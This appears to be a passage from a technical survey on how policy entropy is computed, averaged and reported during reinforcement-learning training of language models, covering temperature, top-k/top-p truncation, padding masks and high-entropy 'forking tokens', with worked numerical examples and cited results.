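Among all distributions with a given entropy h, the tempered version of p is the closest to p in KL divergence. Let r be that tempered version, and let q be any other distribution with entropy h. Since KL(q‖r) is positive, tokens drawn from q have an average surprisal under r greater than h, while tokens drawn from r have an average of exactly h. A token's surprisal under r is its surprisal under p divided by T, plus a constant, so tokens drawn from q also have a higher average surprisal under p than tokens drawn from r. Subtracting h from these two averages under p gives KL(q‖p) and KL(r‖p), so KL(q‖p) is larger.

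In the example, T = 1.5 raises the entropy from 0.773 to 1.006 nats, with a divergence of 0.053 nats. Mixing in a uniform distribution with a weight of about 19% gives the same entropy but a divergence of 0.064 nats. The extra divergence comes largely from D, whose probability rises from 0.013 to 0.057 in the mixture but only to 0.040 at T = 1.5.

Mattei and Loureiro state the theorem for distributions that have a single most probable token and give every token some probability. If two tokens tied for most probable, no positive temperature could lower the entropy to ln 2 or below. They trace a version of the theorem to Sgarro in 1978 and note that it doesn't generally hold for other measures of distance. Being closest in KL divergence doesn't make the added randomness useful.

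Wang, Gu and colleagues apply the result to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate expert answers, often before reinforcement learning. Their method, CurioSFT, trains the model partly to match a slowly updated copy of itself whose token probabilities have been adjusted with a temperature. A formula sets how much entropy to add at each step, up to 0.5 nats, with more for steps that already have high entropy. Because entropy rises steadily with T, a binary search can find the temperature that adds the required amount. For the four-token step, the formula gives 0.149 nats, which requires a temperature of about 1.29.

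Wang, Gu and colleagues tested CurioSFT with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy averaged 48.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 48.1% with an entropy bonus and 51.0% with CurioSFT. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staying close to the original distribution, because average entropy also differed, at 0.36 with the bonus and 0.43 with CurioSFT. A variant with a fixed temperature of 1.3 at every step had slightly higher entropy, at 0.45, but only 49.8% accuracy. Accuracy seems to have depended on where the method added entropy as well as how much it added.

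### Top-k and top-p truncation

Top-k and top-p sampling remove the least likely tokens and divide the remaining probabilities by their sum. Min-p sampling does the same, with the cutoff set at a fixed fraction of the top token's probability.

Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps only A and B, whose probabilities become 0.731 and 0.269. The sampling distribution then has an entropy of 0.582 nats, while the full distribution still has 0.773. Top-p with p = 0.95 gives the same result at T = 1, because A and B together have 95.3% of the probability.

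If the program applies temperature before top-p, the set of tokens that top-p keeps can change with T. At T = 1.5, A and B together have only 88.1% of the probability, so top-p also keeps C. The truncated distribution then has an entropy of 0.872 nats, compared with 1.006 for the full one. C first enters the set at about T = 1.02, where the truncated entropy jumps from 0.59 to 0.72 nats. The derivative formula holds for a truncated distribution only while the set of kept tokens stays the same.

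Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, compare the distribution that generates the text with the policy at T = 1. They call the sampling distribution sharper if it never multiplies a less probable token's probability by a larger factor than a more probable token's, and flatter in the reverse case. Top-k, top-p, min-p and temperatures below 1 all make it sharper, while temperatures above 1 make it flatter. With a temperature above 1 followed by truncation, the distribution can be neither sharper nor flatter. In the example, sampling at T = 1.5 with p = 0.95 multiplies B's probability by 1.22 and C's by 2.37, but reduces D's to zero.

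During training, truncation can cause the program to sample from one distribution and update another. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in which generation and training run asynchronously, describes two remedies. The training program can reuse the set of tokens kept during generation and mask all others before the softmax, or the generation program can sample without truncation at T = 1, as in the study's own experiments. In the example with k = 2, the entropy computed from the masked logits would be 0.582 with the first remedy, while the entropy with the second would be 0.773.

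Dividing the logits by the sampling temperature T during training as well corrects the mismatch that temperature creates between the sampling and training distributions. OpenAI's 2019 code for learning from human preferences did this, according to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). When Hugging Face left out the division in an informal test, the policy drifted from its starting point faster than expected and performed worse.

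### Reporting entropy with its temperature

One set of weights has a different entropy at each temperature, except at steps where the distribution is uniform. The same four logits can give an entropy of 0.478 at one temperature and 0.773 at another, so someone comparing two logs might wrongly conclude that the policy with the lower value had become more certain. A change in temperature can also hide a real change in the policy. If training doubled every logit and the sampling temperature rose from 1 to 2, the logged entropy would stay the same even though the policy had become much more confident at T = 1.

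Two entropy values can be compared only if their reports state the temperature that divided the logits, any truncation used in sampling, and whether the entropy describes the full or the truncated distribution. To compare checkpoints from runs with different sampling settings, a researcher can recompute the entropy of both at the same temperature, without truncation, and on the same texts.

Published entropy figures often omit the temperature. Wang, Gu and colleagues list an average entropy of 0.15 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any further training, but their table gives no temperature for that figure. They generated their evaluation responses at T = 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. Xu and colleagues' curve for the same model starts at about 0.25. The gap could come from a difference in temperature, problems or averaging method. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the entropy that its PPO trainer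 logs as "computed from logits", which doesn't specify the temperature either.

Yang, Yang and colleagues lower the temperature T as each response gets longer, from a maximum of 1.2 to a minimum of 0.1 for their smaller models. Their definition of token-level entropy doesn't include temperature, so it gives the entropy at T = 1. A reader would need the temperature at every step to calculate the entropy of the distributions that produced the text.

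## Averaging over responses and prompts

Xu and colleagues generate 256 responses for each training batch, with up to 3,000 tokens per response for one of their models. A batch can therefore contain 768,000 token-level entropies, but they plot a single value per training step. Producing that value requires several averages. Papers and libraries compute these averages differently, which can change the result by a factor of five.

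### The sequence-level mean

The calculation starts with the token-level entropy Hₜ at each step of a response y. The program adds up these entropies and divides by the number of tokens, |y|, which gives the mean for that response. It then averages the means of the G responses to the same prompt, and finally averages over the N prompts in the batch:

Ĥ = (1/N) Σₙ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yₙ,ᵢ|) Σₜ Hₙ,ᵢ,ₜ

This is the sequence-level mean entropy of the batch. Another batch would give a slightly different value, and what all such batches estimate is an expectation:

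H(π) = E[(1/|y|) Σₜ Hₜ], with x drawn from D and y drawn from π(·|x)

Here x is a prompt, D is the set of prompts, and π is the policy. E is the average over all prompts in D and all responses the policy could generate, each weighted by its probability.

If every prompt has the same number of responses, averaging within prompts first gives the same result as averaging over all responses. The results can differ when a program drops more responses from some prompts than from others. Suppose one prompt keeps eight responses with a mean entropy of 0.2 nats and another keeps two with a mean of 0.6. Averaging by prompt gives 0.40 nats, and averaging over the ten responses gives 0.28.

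Xu and colleagues and *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* both define a policy's entropy as the sequence-level mean. In *No Free Lunch*, a study of training without external rewards, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write policy entropy as an estimate over a data set, and their formula uses one response per prompt.

### The pooled token mean

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, a study of training with many different prompt templates, don't average within each response. They add up the token-level entropies of all responses in the batch and divide by the total number of tokens:

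Ĥ(pooled) = Σᵢ Σₜ Hᵢ,ₜ / Σᵢ |yᵢ|

Suppose a batch contains one response of 10 tokens with a mean entropy of 1.0 and one of 1,000 tokens with a mean entropy of 0.1. The sequence-level mean is (1.0 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55, while the pooled token mean is (10 + 100) / 1,010, or about 0.109. The pooled mean is lower because the long response contributes 99% of the tokens, whereas the sequence-level mean weights both responses equally.

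The gap between the two averages depends on how length and entropy vary together. With h for the mean entropy of a response,

pooled token mean = sequence-level mean + Cov(|y|, h) / mean length

When longer responses have lower mean entropy, as in this example, the covariance is negative and the pooled mean is the smaller of the two averages. If length and mean entropy are uncorrelated across the batch, the two averages are equal.

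*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods by pooling the tokens of all responses to each prompt and then averaging over prompts. In the example, this would give 0.109 if the two responses answered the same prompt and 0.55 if they answered different prompts.

The same choice arises when training libraries average the loss, the quantity that an update reduces. verl pools tokens by default and offers averaging by response as an option. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library also pools by default, which, according to its documentation, "weights long sequences more". A program that uses the same loss-averaging function for entropies gives them the same weighting.

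Splitting a batch across several GPUs can also accidentally turn a pooled mean into a different average. Suppose the short response is on one GPU and the long one is on another. If each GPU computes its own token mean and the program averages the two results, it gets 0.55 instead of 0.109. To avoid this, verl divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, and it stops with an error if a parallel run doesn't supply that number.

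### How response length moves both averages

The pooled mean can change when responses become longer or shorter, even if the mean entropy of every response stays the same:

| Batch | Sequence-level mean | Pooled token mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens at 1.0 and 1,000 tokens at 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.109 |
| 100 tokens at 1.0 and 1,000 tokens at 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.182 |
| 10 tokens at 1.0 and 2,000 tokens at 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.104 |

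The sequence-level mean stays at 0.55 here only because the added tokens have the same mean entropy as the rest of their response. In practice, entropy varies within a response. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the effective number of next tokens in Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and finds that this number often drops smoothly as a response gets longer.

Suppose the first 100 tokens of every response have a mean entropy of 0.5 nats and all later tokens have a mean of 0.1. The mean is then 0.30 for a 200-token response and 0.14 for a 1,000-token response. If training lengthened every response from 200 to 1,000 tokens, the average entropy would fall by more than half, however the responses were weighted, even if entropy at each of the first 200 positions stayed the same. A plot of the average could be mistaken for evidence that the policy had become less random, when the main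 change was in where responses end.

The length limit has a similar effect because it determines which positions enter the average. Xu and colleagues allow 3,000 tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 8,000 for Qwen3-4B-Base, so a difference between the two models' curves could partly come from the late positions that only the second model can reach.

Plotting response length next to entropy helps identify such cases. *VIMPO* (2026) compares a new training method with two versions of GRPO. Average entropy fell almost steadily in both GRPO runs, while with the new method it fell quickly and then recovered slightly several times. The paper links these recoveries to changes in response length, which is plausible, but the two curves alone can't show whether the changes in length caused the recoveries.

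### Whole-sequence entropy

The entropy formula also applies to complete responses if it uses the probabilities of all the responses the policy could write for a prompt, rather than those of possible next tokens. The result is whole-sequence entropy, which the chain rule relates to the token-level values.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it:

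P(y|x) = Πₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the surprisal of a response is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. Whole-sequence entropy is the expected value of this sum. For any given preceding text, the expected surprisal of the next token is the token-level entropy Hₜ. Replacing each token's surprisal by this expected value gives

H(whole) = E[Σₜ Hₜ]

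Responses differ in length, so the sum runs over a random number of steps. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, prove that the formula still holds if the whole-sequence entropy is finite. The preceding text determines whether a response has another token. For example, there is a tenth token if none of the first nine is the end marker, and not otherwise.

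Suppose a policy's first token is A or B, each with probability 1/2. After A, it always draws the end marker. After B, it picks one of four tokens with equal probability and then always draws the end marker. This gives five possible responses, one with probability 1/2 and four with probability 1/8 each. Their entropy is ½ ln 2 + 4 × ⅛ ln 8 = 1.386 nats.

Summing the token-level entropies gives the same result. A response that starts with A has entropies of 0.693 and 0, which add up to 0.693. One that starts with B has entropies of 0.693, 1.386 and 0, which add up to 2.079. Both starts are equally likely, so the expected sum is 1.386. The sequence-level mean is lower, at 0.520, because it divides each response's sum by its length, which is two tokens for A and three for B. In a large batch, the pooled token mean would be about 0.555.

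Dividing a response's total entropy by its length can reverse the direction of change. In the earlier example, lengthening each response from 200 to 1,000 tokens lowered its mean entropy from 0.30 to 0.14 nats per token while raising the sum from 60 to 140 nats. The policy's output became less random per token but more random as a whole, because each additional step with some entropy adds to the number of texts the policy can produce.

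Multiplying the pooled token mean by the mean response length gives the average summed entropy per response, which in the two-response example is 0.109 × 505 = 55 nats. The same multiplication with the sequence-level mean gives 278 nats, about five times too much. A log that records the pooled mean and the mean length for the same tokens is therefore enough to estimate whole-sequence entropy, averaged over prompts.

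### Confusing names

In the term "sequence-level mean entropy", "sequence-level" means that each response counts once in the average. The term does not refer to the entropy of complete responses, which Lu and colleagues call "sequence-level entropy". The "sequence-level entropy estimator" of Huang and colleagues is different again, as it is the total surprisal of one sampled response.

Other terms vary as well. Zhang and colleagues use "trajectory-level entropy" for a reward equal to the average log-probability per token, which is the negative of the average surprisal. They took the formula from earlier work and added the division by length. Xu and colleagues use "policy entropy" for the average over a data set, while *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) uses it for a single step. It is therefore safer to compare formulas than names, and especially to check whether and at what point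 they divide by length.

### Estimating an intractable quantity

Lu and colleagues write that sequence-level entropy would describe diversity more faithfully than token-level entropy, but that it is "intractable to compute" for language models. This is true of the exact value, because a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, too many for any program to go through.

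The value is much easier to estimate. Because whole-sequence entropy is an expected sum, a program can sample responses, add up the token-level entropies of each one and average the sums. Huang and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average. Dividing the numerator of Lu and colleagues' pooled mean by the number of responses gives the same estimate. One of verl's averaging options sums over the tokens of each response and averages the sums, so applying it to entropies would also give this estimate.

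Summing the surprisals of the sampled tokens also gives an unbiased estimate, but usually a noisier one. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) estimates the entropy of the next several tokens by sampling continuations and averaging their exact step entropies. Two to four continuations were enough to make the noise very low. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to the KL divergence between two models.

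However, using exact step entropies doesn't always reduce the noise. If the policy in the five-response example started with A one time in five instead of one time in two, all five responses would be equally likely. Each would have a total surprisal of ln 5, or 1.609, so a single sample would give the exact whole-sequence entropy. The sum of the token-level entropies would be 0.500 for the response that starts with A and 1.887 for each of the others, and only the average over all five would equal the whole-sequence entropy.

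*LLM Probability Concentration* used 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 sampled responses to estimate the whole-sequence entropy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on exam questions. The estimate rose with the number of samples, and the paper concludes that small samples underestimate entropy because they miss the long tail of rare responses.

This is consistent with the proof that the estimate is unbiased, because an unbiased estimate can be too low in most samples if it is far too high in a few. In the earlier example of a 93.5% favourite with a long tail, most single draws have a surprisal of only about a tenth of the entropy. An estimate based on how often each response occurs in the sample would be too low even on average, because responses that never appear contribute nothing.

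### Which tokens to include

The formulas apply only to tokens that belong to a response. A batch is stored as a rectangular table, so the program adds padding tokens to short responses until all rows have the same length. The model outputs logits at the padding positions too, but these have no bearing on what the policy would write. The program excludes them with a mask that has a 1 for each token to include and a 0 for each token to leave out.

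*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives an entropy calculation that takes a plain mean over all positions. This is fine as an illustration, but if the batch contains padding, the calculation needs a mask to exclude it. In the example with responses of 10 and 1,000 tokens, the table has 2,000 positions, of which 990 are padding. The plain mean would be 0.055 nats if the padding positions had zero entropy, about half the pooled token mean, and 1.045 nats if they had an entropy of 2 nats each.

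The mask should also exclude the prompt, which the policy didn't write, and any outside text inserted during a response. When a model calls a search engine or runs code, for example, the program adds the result to the text. Entropy at those positions reflects how well the model can predict the tool's output, rather than its uncertainty about what to generate next. An older version of verl's source code uses the response mask to skip these "observation tokens" when computing advantages.

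The boundary between prompt and response can also vary within a run. Some of the templates used by Lu and colleagues ask the model to put its reasoning between special tags, and in some variants the program writes the opening tag itself. A trained model probably has almost no entropy at a tag it always writes, so when the program supplies the tag, the average loses a near-zero value and rises slightly. The effect is tiny in a response of several hundred tokens, but in very short responses even the end marker matters. Adding an end marker with zero entropy to the 10-token response in the example lowers its mean from 1.0 to 0.91.

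### Which version of the policy

Xu and colleagues make eight updates from each batch in their standard GRPO runs, and Lu and colleagues make four. Entropy computed before the first update is that of the policy that generated the responses, while entropy computed during the updates and then averaged combines several successive versions of the policy. Each version processes a different part of the batch, so entropy can also change between updates because the prompts differ.

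After the first update on a batch, the current policy differs from the one that generated the text, so the logged value only approximates the sequence-level mean. The difference is probably small when updates are small. Xu and colleagues also tested strict on-policy runs, which make one update per batch and so remove the difference.

### Which prompts

Most logged entropy values come from training prompts because the program has already generated responses to them. Hao and colleagues also estimate entropy from the training set and observe that the estimate generalizes well to unseen data such as test sets.

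This is reassuring for test problems that resemble the training problems, but entropy can differ a lot between subjects. When Liu and colleagues mixed general-knowledge questions into training for a specialized field, average entropy stayed considerably lower on the specialized questions.

A combined average would depend on the mix of specialized and general questions. The final version of their method uses 32 specialized and 384 general questions. Suppose entropy averages 0.2 nats on the specialized questions and 0.4 on the general ones, and the program samples all questions equally often. The combined average would be 0.385 nats, and a collapse to zero on the specialized questions would lower it only to 0.369.

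The mix of prompts can also change unintentionally during training. Because *DAPO* keeps only prompts with both correct and incorrect responses, easy problems drop out of the batch as the policy improves, and some problems that were once too hard enter it. If the program averages entropy only over the remaining prompts, part of any change in the curve may come from this turnover. Generating responses to a fixed set of held-out prompts at regular intervals avoids the problem but requires extra generation.

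### Noise and smoothing

The average entropy over a batch is less precise than it would be if the batch's hundreds of thousands of tokens were independent. Tokens in the same response share their preceding text, and responses to the same prompt deal with the same problem. Much of the noise comes from which prompts happen to be in the batch.

Suppose the mean entropy of a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.10 nats across prompts, and responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.05 around that prompt's mean. The standard error of the sequence-level mean is then

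√(0.10² / N + 0.05² / (N × G))

For the 32 prompts and 8 responses per prompt that Xu and colleagues use, this is 0.018 nats. Doubling the number of responses per prompt barely changes it. With Lu and colleagues' 128 prompts, also with 8 responses each, it falls to 0.009 nats. On these assumptions, a change of 0.02 nats between two consecutive batches of 32 prompts could easily be noise.

Many plots therefore show a moving average. *VIMPO* draws the raw values as faint lines and the moving average as solid ones. Showing only the smoothed line can hide when a change happened. If entropy falls steadily from 0.25 to 0.05 over 50 training steps, the average over the latest 20 steps is still 0.088 at the end of the fall.

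Smoothing also shrinks brief changes in entropy. A jump of 1 nat that lasts for a single training step raises a 20-step average by only 0.05 nats. Lu and colleagues found that sharp entropy spikes and unstable fluctuations often occurred when training broke down, so smoothing may hide signs of failure.

### Entropy on text the policy wrote itself

Even with the right mask, a fixed set of prompts and no noise, average entropy can change for two reasons. The policy's next-token distribution may have higher or lower entropy after the same preceding text. Or most of these distributions may stay the same while the policy starts to write different responses, which have more positions where entropy is high or more where it is low.

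Suppose a policy solves a problem either by algebra, with a mean entropy of 0.2 nats per step, or by trial and error, with a mean of 0.6, and responses are equally long in both cases. If the policy picks each method half the time, average entropy is 0.40. If training makes it pick algebra nine times out of ten, the average falls to 0.24, even though entropy has changed only at the step where the policy picks the method.

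Both effects appear when Huang and colleagues differentiate whole-sequence entropy with respect to a model's parameters. The gradient has two terms:

∇H(whole) = E[(Σₜ Hₜ) ∇ ln P(y|x)] + E[∇ Σₜ Hₜ]

The left term describes how the policy becomes more or less likely to write texts with high total entropy. The right term describes how entropy changes at each step of the texts already sampled. Huang and colleagues, who adapt a speech-recognition model to new recordings by lowering its entropy, point out that several earlier methods used only the right term, and so left out the effect of changes in which texts the model writes.

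### Measurement on fixed states

To separate the two effects, a researcher can store a set of texts and run every version of the policy on them. All versions then receive the same states, where a state is a prompt plus the part of the response written so far, so any difference in entropy comes from the policy's distributions. This also removes the noise from changing prompts. The comparison needs no new text if it uses the full token distributions.

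Combined with the usual measurement, this splits the total change into two parts:

total change = (new policy on old text − old policy on old text) + (new policy on new text − new policy on old text)

In the two-method example, excluding the step that picks the method, this is −0.16 = (0.40 − 0.40) + (0.24 − 0.40). The first term is zero, so the whole decline comes from the change in the texts.

A trained policy may rarely reach fixed states taken from an earlier version's responses, so its entropy there can change without much effect on its actual responses. Taking states from several stages of training reduces this problem, but the usual average over the policy's own responses is still necessary to describe what it currently generates.

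*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed states to compare agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. All the agents started from the same model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. One was trained further with ARPO, a form of GRPO that reuses successful attempts. Two others learned by imitating successful attempts that a search procedure had found, one using attempts from an undisturbed desktop ("clean") and the other using attempts from a desktop with interruptions such as pop-up windows ("noisy").

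The team collected 54 held-out states from the early steps of 12 tasks. At each state, they sampled eight actions from each policy at a temperature of 1. They grouped actions of the same type, such as clicks, at roughly the same place on the screen, then calculated the entropy over the groups.

| Policy | Entropy (bits) | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.282 | 0.889 | 2.43 |
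| ARPO | 0.887 | 0.615 | 1.85 |
| ENVS, clean | 1.640 | 1.137 | 3.12 |
| ENVS, noisy | 1.729 | 1.198 | 3.31 |

The states were the same for all policies, so ARPO's lower value comes from a narrower choice of actions in those states, not from reaching easier or more predictable screens. The higher values for ENVS fit its training data, in which the search could keep up to three different actions for the same state.

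These numbers are closer to the whole-sequence entropy of one action, after equivalent actions are grouped, and can't be compared with the token-level averages in a training log. A mouse click takes several tokens to write, including its coordinates, and two clicks a few pixels apart can count as the same action.

Eight samples per state also limit its precision. The estimate can't exceed 3 bits and tends to be too low. For an even choice between two actions, the true entropy is 1 bit, but eight samples give 0.90 on average. The error is usually larger for more varied policies, so the true gaps may be somewhat wider than the table shows. Zhou and colleagues didn't repeat the training of every method, so it's unclear how much the values would vary between runs.

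## How entropy is spread over the steps of a response

In language models, the average entropy describes a typical step poorly because most steps have an entropy that is not close to it. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in its step-by-step reasoning mode on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at T = 1 and computed the entropy at more than a million steps. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of the steps and above 0.672 nats at only 20%.

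If only two tokens are possible, an entropy of 0.01 nats means the more likely one has a probability of about 99.9%, while 0.672 nats corresponds to a 60/40 choice. A fifth of the steps have entropy above 0.672 nats and another 29% are above 0.01, so the mean must be at least 0.137 nats, more than thirteen times the median.

### Words at high and low entropy

Wang and colleagues looked at which words go with uncertainty by averaging each token's entropy over all its occurrences, excluding tokens that occurred 100 times or fewer. Many of the tokens with the highest averages connect one piece of reasoning to the next, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", or introduce an assumption, such as "suppose" and "define". The tokens with the lowest averages are mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. The team calls the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because the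 reasoning could continue in several directions after them.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) finds the same pattern but argues against sorting tokens into just two classes, because low-entropy tokens include both routine steps and confident mistakes.

In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared average entropies within the responses that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave to mathematics problems. Connecting words had higher entropy than other tokens, and sentences containing words such as "verify" or "check" had higher entropy than other sentences. The team also looked for behaviour that was rare before reinforcement learning. They converted each sentence into a vector representing its meaning and measured how far the trained model's sentences were from the five most similar ones by the untrained model. The most distant 10% had higher entropy than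 the rest. In one example, the model converted a system of logarithmic equations into a linear one.

A keyword search can't distinguish a real check from the mere announcement of one. The result for rare sentences may also hold partly by construction, since a policy is more likely to write something unusual where it has several plausible tokens to choose from.

In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) dispute the link between high entropy and connecting words. They examined Qwen3-14B-Base at the first step of GRPO training. The most prominent tokens among the 1% with the highest entropy were common ones such as "sqrt", "times" and line breaks, while "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" stood out among the 1% with the lowest probability.

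Both observations can be true, because a symbol that occurs thousands of times can be common among the most uncertain steps even if its average entropy is low. Wang and colleagues rank tokens by average entropy, whereas Huang and colleagues look at which tokens occur at the most uncertain steps. The studies also use different models: Qwen3-8B, a finished reasoning model, and Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model.

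A model can also generate the same word with very different levels of confidence. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tracks "Wait" through a single response. At token 54, its log-probability was 0.47 standard deviations above the response's mean, and it led the model to identify a misreading of the problem. At token 1,273, it was 4.13 standard deviations below the mean, and the model reopened a step it had already confirmed, using about 700 tokens. This is one response, and the measure is surprisal rather than entropy, but it shows that a list of words is a poor substitute for measuring each step.

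### Separate temperatures for uncertain steps

Wang and colleagues tested the role of forking tokens by using one temperature for steps with an entropy above 0.672 and another for all other steps. They kept one temperature at 1, varied the other, and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025. Lowering the temperature of the high-entropy steps hurt accuracy much more than lowering that of the other steps. Raising the temperature of the high-entropy steps gave much better results than raising that of the other steps, which could produce nonsense.

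Some of this difference follows from the softmax alone, because lowering the temperature barely changes near-certain steps, while raising it can cause errors. The low-entropy group contained four fifths of the steps, so raising the temperature there created many more chances for an error. The test supports avoiding added randomness at near-certain steps, but it is weaker evidence that randomness at the other steps improves reasoning.

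### Training on a fifth of the steps

The same team then trained models with updates from only the most uncertain steps. The policy still wrote complete responses, but the program ranked all steps in a batch by entropy and ignored the lower 80% when it computed the update. Otherwise the runs followed the *DAPO* recipe, including its looser upper clipping limit. The scores are percentages of correct answers over 16 responses per problem:

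| Base model | Steps used | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | all | 33.3 | 25.4 | 53.7 | 4,022 |
| Qwen3-8B | top 20% | 34.6 | 26.3 | 54.2 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | all | 45.2 | 38.1 | 61.4 | 4,752 |
| Qwen3-14B | top 20% | 50.4 | 42.9 | 64.4 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | all | 55.8 | 45.6 | 66.6 | 5,849 |
| Qwen3-32B | top 20% | 63.5 | 56.7 | 70.7 | 7,227 |

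The gain grew with model size. On AIME 2025, it was 4 correct answers out of 480 for the 8B model and 53 for the 32B model. The 32B model also did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, although its training problems were mostly mathematical.

The 8B model scored about the same when trained on the 10%, 20% or 50% of steps with the highest entropy. The larger models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%, and clearly worse with all steps. Training the 8B model on only the lower 80% substantially reduced its performance. Average entropy was highest with the top 20% during most of the training.

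Responses became longer at every model size, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning. When the team continued training the 32B model with a length limit of 29,696 tokens instead of 20,480, its AIME 2024 score rose from 63.5 to 68.1.

The experiment also included Llama-3.1-8B, which initially solved only about 1% of the training problems and needed prior training on responses from a Qwen model. Using the top 20% was again better, but both versions scored so low that Wang and colleagues call this result less convincing.

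The way the update works helps explain why most steps are dispensable. When the policy draws a token, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits is 1 − p for that token and −p for every other token, where p is each token's own probability. If a token has a probability of 99.9%, drawing it gives a gradient of only about 0.001 for its logit. In a 60/40 choice, the gradient for the drawn token's logit is 0.4 or 0.6, depending on which token is drawn. Low-entropy steps therefore contribute little to the update unless the policy draws an unlikely token.

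Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed this concentration directly in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*. Once performance had begun to level off, more than 99% of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 after an update, and the larger changes were mainly in high-entropy tokens. Among the most strongly changed tokens, numbers and mathematical symbols made up the largest proportion (0.039) and logical connectors the smallest (0.031). This fits poorly with the idea that reinforcement learning mainly adjusts connectors such as "however".

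### Stability of the high-entropy positions

Wang and colleagues also checked whether training changed which positions in a text had high entropy. They took responses from a fully trained Qwen3-14B, ran earlier versions of the model on the same texts, and marked the 20% of positions with the highest entropy for each version. Overlap with the base model's positions was 98.7% after 112 training steps, fell to 93.0% by step 160, stayed there until step 800, and ended at 86.7% at step 1,360. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 20%.

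The comparison concerns only the ranking of steps, however. If training halved the entropy at every step, the overlap would still be 100%.

In this run, the steps with the highest entropy in the base model also tended to gain the most entropy. By contrast, Huang and colleagues report that after 256 training steps of plain GRPO, words such as "wait" and "perhaps" had become concentrated at low-entropy steps where they were highly probable. The model therefore used them when it was already confident.

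### Later tests of the 20% result

Huang and colleagues repeated the top-20% training in their own setup. With one update per batch, Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 57.5% on five mathematics benchmarks when trained on the top 20% of steps and 57.4% when trained on all steps. With eight updates per batch, plain GRPO scored 51.1%, the top-20% method scored 55.9%, and training on all steps with *DAPO*'s looser clipping limit scored 56.2%. For the older Qwen2.5-32B, plain GRPO scored 47.3% and the other two methods both scored 51.5%.

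Wang and colleagues used the looser limit in both runs, so the last two figures for each model are the closest match to their comparison. Those figures show no benefit from dropping the low-entropy steps. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens. In the original experiment, the 14B model trained on the top 20% averaged about 12,000 tokens on AIME problems, so the shorter length limit may have removed much of its advantage.

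Huang and colleagues propose limiting the penalty on certain improbable tokens in wrong responses. A 14B model trained this way, with one update per batch, scored 60.2%. When they instead limited the penalty on the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy, rather than the 1% with the lowest probability, performance didn't improve, and average entropy spiked briefly and then collapsed.

Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, combine both quantities in a relative surprisal index:

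RSI = 1 − surprisal / entropy

The index is positive for a drawn token that is less surprising than average for its step and negative for one that is more surprising. In the four-token example with an entropy of 0.773 nats, it is 0.53 for A, −0.76 for B, −3.35 for C and −4.64 for D. Lv and colleagues update only on tokens within a chosen interval, which excludes both predictable tokens and very unlikely ones. An interval from −1 to 0.5, for example, would keep only B.

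On competition problems, this method scored two to three percentage points higher than GRPO with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and it also beat the top-20% rule. Its responses were shorter than GRPO's, so the gain doesn't depend on longer reasoning. All three models are smaller than those for which Wang and colleagues reported clear gains.

Other methods keep the low-entropy steps but treat them differently from the high-entropy ones. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) trains on all tokens and applies separate constraints to the two groups to preserve the base model's abilities while allowing more exploration.

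In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng and colleagues add a bonus to the advantage at uncertain steps. In the conference version, the bonus for GRPO is 0.4 times the entropy, capped at half the size of the original advantage. At a step with an entropy of 1.2 nats, an advantage of +1.73 becomes +2.21, and one of −0.58 becomes −0.29. Because of the cap, the bonus can at most halve a penalty and never turns it into a reward.

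With Qwen2.5-7B, the bonus raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 11.9% to 12.6%. The share of problems with at least one right answer in 256 attempts rose more, from 46.7% to 56.7%, a gain of three problems out of thirty. But for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on AMC 2023, an easier competition, the bonus lowered the share of problems solved within 128 attempts by 4.8 percentage points.

Although the bonus favours high-entropy steps, average entropy was slightly lower with it than in the GRPO run without it. The trained model used connecting words and self-checks more often, but was more certain when it did so. A reader who saw only the average could have concluded that this kind of reasoning had become rarer.

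### Entropy by position

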